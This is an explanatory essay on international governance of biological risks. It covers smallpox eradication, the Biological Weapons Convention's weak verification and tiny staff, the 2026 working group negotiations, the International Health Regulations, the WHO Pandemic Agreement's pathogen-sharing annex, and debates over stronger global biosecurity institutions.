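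Some defences don't need every country to take part. Clean indoor air protects a country's own people even if its neighbours do nothing, and a single country that invents a vaccine can share it with the rest. For defences that do depend on the weakest link, that link is probably among the few dozen countries, out of 195, that have advanced laboratories. Many more countries will matter if biotechnology becomes much easier to use.

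### How the world eradicated smallpox

States have solved a weakest-link problem before, by eradicating smallpox. As long as one country still had the disease, it could return to all the others. Millett and Snyder-Beattie write that smallpox killed perhaps ten times as many people in the twentieth century as the 1918 influenza, which would be about 500 million, though other estimates are closer to 300 million.

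In 1958 the Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign to eradicate smallpox, and it donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. The United States supplied money and many of the specialists. When the WHO stepped up the campaign in 1967, at least ten million people a year were still catching the disease. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. The campaign cost about $300 million, and rich countries soon recovered their share because they could stop vaccinating their own citizens.

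The two superpowers managed this in the middle of the Cold War, without a world government or any means of forcing countries to take part. But smallpox was an unusually good target:

- It infected only humans, so it couldn't survive in animals and return.
- It caused an obvious rash, and people rarely spread it before they felt ill.
- One dose of a cheap vaccine that tolerated heat gave years of protection.

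Smallpox eradication also didn't require governments to give up anything valuable, and health workers could check progress themselves by going from village to village looking for the rash. Controls on biological weapons ask states to restrict work that may have military or commercial value, and outsiders can't easily see whether they have done so. The Soviet Union's record shows how different the two problems are, since its military was developing the smallpox virus as a weapon while its vaccine was helping to end the disease.

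### What the Biological Weapons Convention bans

The BWC forbids its members to develop, produce, acquire, transfer or stockpile biological weapons, and the members have agreed that the ban also covers use. It has 189 members, and another four states have signed but not ratified it, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

The Biological Weapons Convention's ban covers any biological agent or toxin whose type or quantity can't be justified by protective or other peaceful purposes, rather than a fixed list of microbes. This wording extends the ban to pathogens that nobody had imagined when the treaty opened for signature in 1972, but it also means that a breach depends on what somebody intends to do with a pathogen.

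The negotiators of the Biological Weapons Convention included no inspections in the treaty. Many governments doubted that biological weapons had much military value, and the Soviet Union opposed intrusive checks on its territory. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. In 2022, Russia brought accusations about laboratories in Ukraine to the Council and proposed an investigation. The Council rejected the proposal, and only China voted with Russia.

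The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that took formal custody of the BWC, yet it expanded its weapons programme after joining. According to the histories that Millett and Snyder-Beattie use, the programme ended in 1992, 17 years after the treaty took effect. Western governments were suspicious after the 1979 anthrax leak, which Moscow blamed on contaminated meat, but they learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. South Africa, also a member, ran a smaller programme from 1981 to 1994.

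In 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to add verification. The draft required states to declare relevant facilities and accept visits to them. It also provided for investigations of suspected breaches and a permanent organisation to carry them out. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that it would expose defence and company secrets without catching determined cheats. Other governments had doubts about parts of the text, but the American refusal ended the talks.

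CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) is a set of daily reports by Richard Guthrie, an independent observer who has followed the treaty's meetings for two decades. He argues that critics who call the BWC weak overlook that biological weapons have not become as widespread as many commentators feared, and he gives the treaty much of the credit. It is hard to say how much it deserves, because most states might have avoided such unpredictable weapons anyway. The ban does at least make it harder for a government to defend having them.

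### A treaty with about four staff

The BWC has a small support unit in Geneva that arranges meetings and collects reports from members. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, has its own inspectors and laboratory. The figures below are approximate.

| | BWC | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in 2017 | 3 | Nearly 500 |
| Budget in 2017 | $1.4 million | €67 million |
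| Staff in the mid-2020s | 4 | About 500 |
| Yearly budget in the mid-2020s | About $2 million | About €80 million |

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has consistently had a budget roughly 40 to 50 times that of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord remarked that the BWC had a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant.

Comparing the BWC with the OPCW is slightly unfair, because the OPCW needed inspectors to oversee the destruction of huge declared stockpiles, while no BWC member admits to having a stockpile. More money wouldn't give the BWC's staff the right to enter a laboratory. But a staff of four can do little to analyse the reports members send or follow scientific developments.

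The OPCW also shows that verification can expose a violation without stopping it. Syria joined the chemical treaty in 2013, and OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had gone on using chemical weapons. The investigators had no power to stop the attacks, and the other members responded by suspending Syria's voting rights in 2021.

### What could inspections show?

An inspector can weigh a stock of nerve agent and compare it with a declaration. Measuring quantities is much less useful in biology, because microbes multiply and a small sample can matter as much as a large one. So much equipment and research is dual use that inspectors also have to judge a laboratory's purpose by checking staff records, safety arrangements and whether the work makes sense as medicine.

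Supporters of inspections reply that they can be useful without being conclusive. Suppose a government spreads a secret programme over 12 sites, and inspectors who visit all of them have only a 10% chance of noticing something suspicious at each. If those chances are independent, the probability that they notice something somewhere is:

1 − 0.9<sup>12</sup> ≈ 72%

A programme on the Soviet scale, with more than a dozen secret laboratories, would run a serious risk of exposure, while a few people working in one laboratory would face only a 10% chance of it. Inspections are therefore better suited to detecting large state programmes than terrorists, who are mainly a matter for national police and regulators.

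False accusations are a bigger problem in international inspections than in domestic policing, because each one can damage relations between states. If inspectors visited 2,000 innocent laboratories and suspected 1% of them, they would have 20 false suspicions to resolve. They would need a confidential way to do this before anyone made a public accusation.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise to report each year on their high-security laboratories, defence research and unusual outbreaks, but in recent years little more than half have done so. Even a false declaration can be informative if it conflicts with a country's scientific publications or purchases. AI could make such comparisons across thousands of documents in many languages. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead work on an AI verification system for the treaty.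 Such a system could help identify where to ask questions, but it couldn't establish what a laboratory was for. Other governments would also have to trust whoever built the software and chose the data.

The UN has a separate procedure for investigating the alleged use of biological or chemical weapons. The procedure, which the General Assembly authorised in 1987, lets the secretary-general send experts from a list that member states supply. So far, it has been used only to investigate chemical weapons. In October 2026, Russia, China and 16 other countries asked for a review of its rules, which have hardly changed since 1990 apart from some technical appendices revised in 2007 (闫, 2026, *中俄等18国发表联合声明*). Updating rules this old is reasonable, but a review would also give governments that dislike the procedure a chance to weaken it.

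### The negotiations to strengthen the treaty

In 2022, BWC members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, with 60 days of meetings over four years. Its draft report contains three main proposals.

A scientific advisory body would assess how new technology affects the treaty. Experts would serve in a personal capacity, and the body would report to members every year. In August, the group's chair cited AI-designed viruses as an example of why members need such advice.

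A cooperation mechanism, with a voluntary trust fund and a small steering group, would help countries that want better laboratories, training and disease surveillance. Many developing countries consider it as important as the scientific body, and negotiators have kept the texts on the two closely matched.

The draft would only create another group to continue discussing verification. Members disagree about whether every measure must be legally binding or some could be voluntary. Even if they adopt the whole report, inspections will still be years away.

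The group decides by consensus, so any one member can block a proposal. If each of the 189 members independently had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one block would be 85%. The treaty's members therefore face a second weakest-link problem when they try to fix the first. Guthrie writes in CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) that "just a few delegations" are holding up progress.

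He names Iran and Russia as the two that have raised objections in recent sessions. Russia wants members to consider its proposal for reports on military laboratories abroad, and it objects to letting observers address meetings. The United States has also resisted parts of the draft:

- It questioned the references to legally binding verification.
- It opposed letting bodies that aren't members of the treaty, such as the European Union, pay into the trust fund. Every other delegation that spoke on the point wanted a wider pool of donors.
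- It wanted to delete a reference to the Tianjin guidelines, a code of conduct for scientists. Guthrie (2025) notes that it had pressed members to endorse the same guidelines in 2022.

Countries have disagreed for much longer about exports. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes transfer controls as still deeply contested after the August session. Some countries want easier access to biological materials and equipment for peaceful use, while others insist on their right to refuse sales that might help a weapons programme. Both sides can cite the treaty, which forbids helping anyone to make weapons but also commits members to the fullest possible exchange for peaceful purposes.

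The group failed to finish its report in December 2025, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025). It made better progress in 2026, when the share of the text that delegates had agreed on, formally or informally, rose from about 60% at the start of the February session to 75% by its end and 93.5% by the end of August. But the remaining passages are the hardest, and every agreement is provisional, so if members can't accept the whole report, none of the agreed text binds them.

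The tenth and last planned session opened on 7 December 2026, with five days to complete the work. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week. Members are due to meet again from 14 to 16 December and choose dates for the treaty's next review conference in 2027, which would decide whether to adopt the recommendations. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) also allows for an earlier special conference if members ask for one.

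Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie doubts that many governments would pay for another four years of talks. Some delegates have privately wondered whether a different forum might do better. Guthrie thinks the obvious choice would be the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. Working through it would avoid the dispute over trade and assistance, but the protocol doesn't ban possession, so it could replace only some of what the BWC is supposed to do.

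### The duty to report an outbreak

Once a disease is spreading, the main rules are the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 parties. A government must assess an urgent event within 48 hours of learning of it. If the event might become an international emergency, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of that assessment. The WHO can also act on unofficial reports by asking the government to confirm them. Countries must maintain enough laboratories and trained staff to detect outbreaks.

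The regulations carry no penalties, and reporting an outbreak can hurt the country that does it. When scientists in southern Africa reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, other countries quickly banned flights from the region. A government that expects the same treatment may want to wait for more evidence before reporting. If infections double every three days, a week's delay means about five times as many infections when the response begins.

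Amendments to the International Health Regulations that took effect in September 2025 added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and a commitment to more equal access to medical products. They didn't give the WHO power to enter a country or punish one that hides an outbreak.

### The bargain behind the Pandemic Agreement

The WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, after more than three years of negotiation. The WHO describes it as legally binding, but it won't bind any country until 60 have ratified it, and none can ratify it until members agree on an annex about sharing pathogens.

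Under the annex, countries where new diseases appear would quickly share samples and genetic sequences, and would receive vaccines, tests and treatments in return. During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their production available to the WHO, at least half of it as a donation. If they made ten billion vaccine doses in a year, the WHO would get two billion, enough to give two doses to about one person in eight worldwide.

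Developing countries have good reason to want benefits promised before they share pathogen samples. In 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because foreign companies were using them to develop vaccines that it couldn't afford. The dispute led to an influenza-specific WHO arrangement in 2011. During Covid-19, rich countries bought most of the early vaccine supply.

Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, compares the two designs that negotiators received in July 2026.

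| | African countries' proposal | European Union's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Samples and data | Stay under the control of the countries that supply them | Pass through existing laboratories and databases under shared rules |
| Conditions of access | Users accept binding obligations early | Conditions vary with the route of access |
| Priority | State control and a guaranteed return | Flexibility and wide participation |

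Both designs would use a network of laboratories coordinated by the WHO, give each sample a permanent identifier so that others could trace it, and include binding contracts. The dispute is about when a contract should apply and how much it should settle in advance.

More than 80 countries, mostly developing ones, proposed standard contracts in December 2025. They argue that it is better to secure promises before a pandemic than to rely on goodwill during one. The EU and other industrialised countries fear that imposing full obligations on every researcher from the start would slow work on vaccines, burden small companies and encourage people to avoid the system. Indonesia's delegate responds that it is not unusual to want to know what each side has committed to (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need for Binding Contracts With Pharma*).

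Some countries won't accept a duty to share pathogens without a guaranteed return. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that a delegate from a developing country said their country would refuse such a duty as long as rich countries opposed contracts and benefits in the early stages of an outbreak. Many wealthy countries want governments to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. Others want to assess the danger first, especially when scientists find a virus in remote wildlife and it isn't infecting people.

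Scientists can sometimes share important data without a treaty. Chinese researchers published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and companies started designing vaccines within days. But this depended on the researchers' willingness to publish, and access to the sequence didn't guarantee access to a vaccine. For an engineered pathogen, sharing the sequence through a database that requires users to register might help limit misuse, but vaccine makers would still need fast access.

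Negotiators missed their original May 2026 deadline for the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS) and gave themselves another year. After two weeks of talks in November, the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on both access and benefits. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) counts nine rounds since July 2025 without a deal and lists three more for January, February and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that governments have again promised to finish by the World Health Assembly in May 2027.

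### The American withdrawal from the WHO

The United States left the WHO in January 2026, a year after President Trump ordered the withdrawal. It had been the organisation's largest donor, providing roughly 15% of its money. The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth. The United States had already left the negotiations on the Pandemic Agreement and rejected the amendments to the health regulations.

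This removes a country with many of the world's leading vaccine companies from the bargain. The annex could still cover those companies, because manufacturers would sign contracts directly with the WHO, and some might accept the terms to get samples early. But the United States has sought its own agreements with African governments that include access to pathogen samples. If a rich country can get samples this way, its companies have less reason to join a system that requires them to share their products.

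The withdrawal also weakens surveillance. American health agencies ran or paid for much of the international work on detecting disease, and the WHO has fewer people to take it over. The United States remains a member of the BWC, so it still has a say and a veto in talks on biological weapons.

### How far this is from strong global governance

Bostrom argues that the world may need a reliable way to make states cooperate even when cooperating goes against their vital security interests. Neither system comes close to providing one.

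| What strong governance would need | Biological weapons | Outbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| A way to discover violations | Declarations that many members don't submit, and no routine inspections | Duty to report, with WHO inquiries into unofficial reports |
| A way to stop a violator | A Security Council that permanent members can block | No penalties |
| A way to keep states in | Members can leave on three months' notice | The largest donor has left the WHO |

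The Security Council has occasionally imposed rules on all states. In 2004, its Resolution 1540 required every state to pass and enforce laws to keep terrorists from acquiring biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. This is the nearest existing model for compulsory biosecurity standards. But governments have applied it very unevenly, and the Council is unlikely to enforce such a rule against one of its permanent members.

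Those who think modest cooperation is enough can point out that it has survived bad relations between great powers. Smallpox eradication needed no enforcement, and few states now appear to want biological weapons. A pathogen that could kill everyone would threaten the government that made it, so states have a selfish reason for restraint that they lack on problems such as climate change. Better reporting, shared samples and help for weak laboratories would reduce the danger without creating an institution that might abuse its power. If the superforecasters are right that an engineered pathogen has only a 0.01% chance of causing extinction by 2100, these measures seem proportionate.

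The case against relying on states to coordinate starts with the Soviet Union, which had good reason to fear a pandemic but still built the largest biological weapons programme in history while belonging to the treaty that banned it. Self-interest doesn't restrain a careless laboratory or a group that wants to die with everyone else. The present system also changes slowly. After the protocol failed, members took 21 years to put verification back on the agenda, and the review conference after next isn't due until 2032. By then, AI models and biotechnology could enable far more people to cause a pandemic. For someone who accepts Ord's estimate of 1 in 30, a system that any government can block or leave offers too little protection.

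States' failure to coordinate is a good argument that the present arrangements are inadequate, but a weaker one for a much stronger central authority. The same governments would have to agree to create that authority, and they haven't managed to agree on a scientific advisory committee. Imposing it by force could start the kind of war in which states have used biological weapons before.

Smaller groups of states could act sooner. They could pay for safer laboratories in poorer countries, inspect one another voluntarily, and make access to their markets depend on biosecurity standards, as the American rules on DNA suppliers begin to do. The Montreal Protocol similarly gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade in ozone-damaging chemicals with those that stayed out. Such a group could raise standards in most places where advanced biology happens, but it would have much less influence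 over a secret military programme, because a government that considers a weapon vital to its survival may accept the loss of trade.
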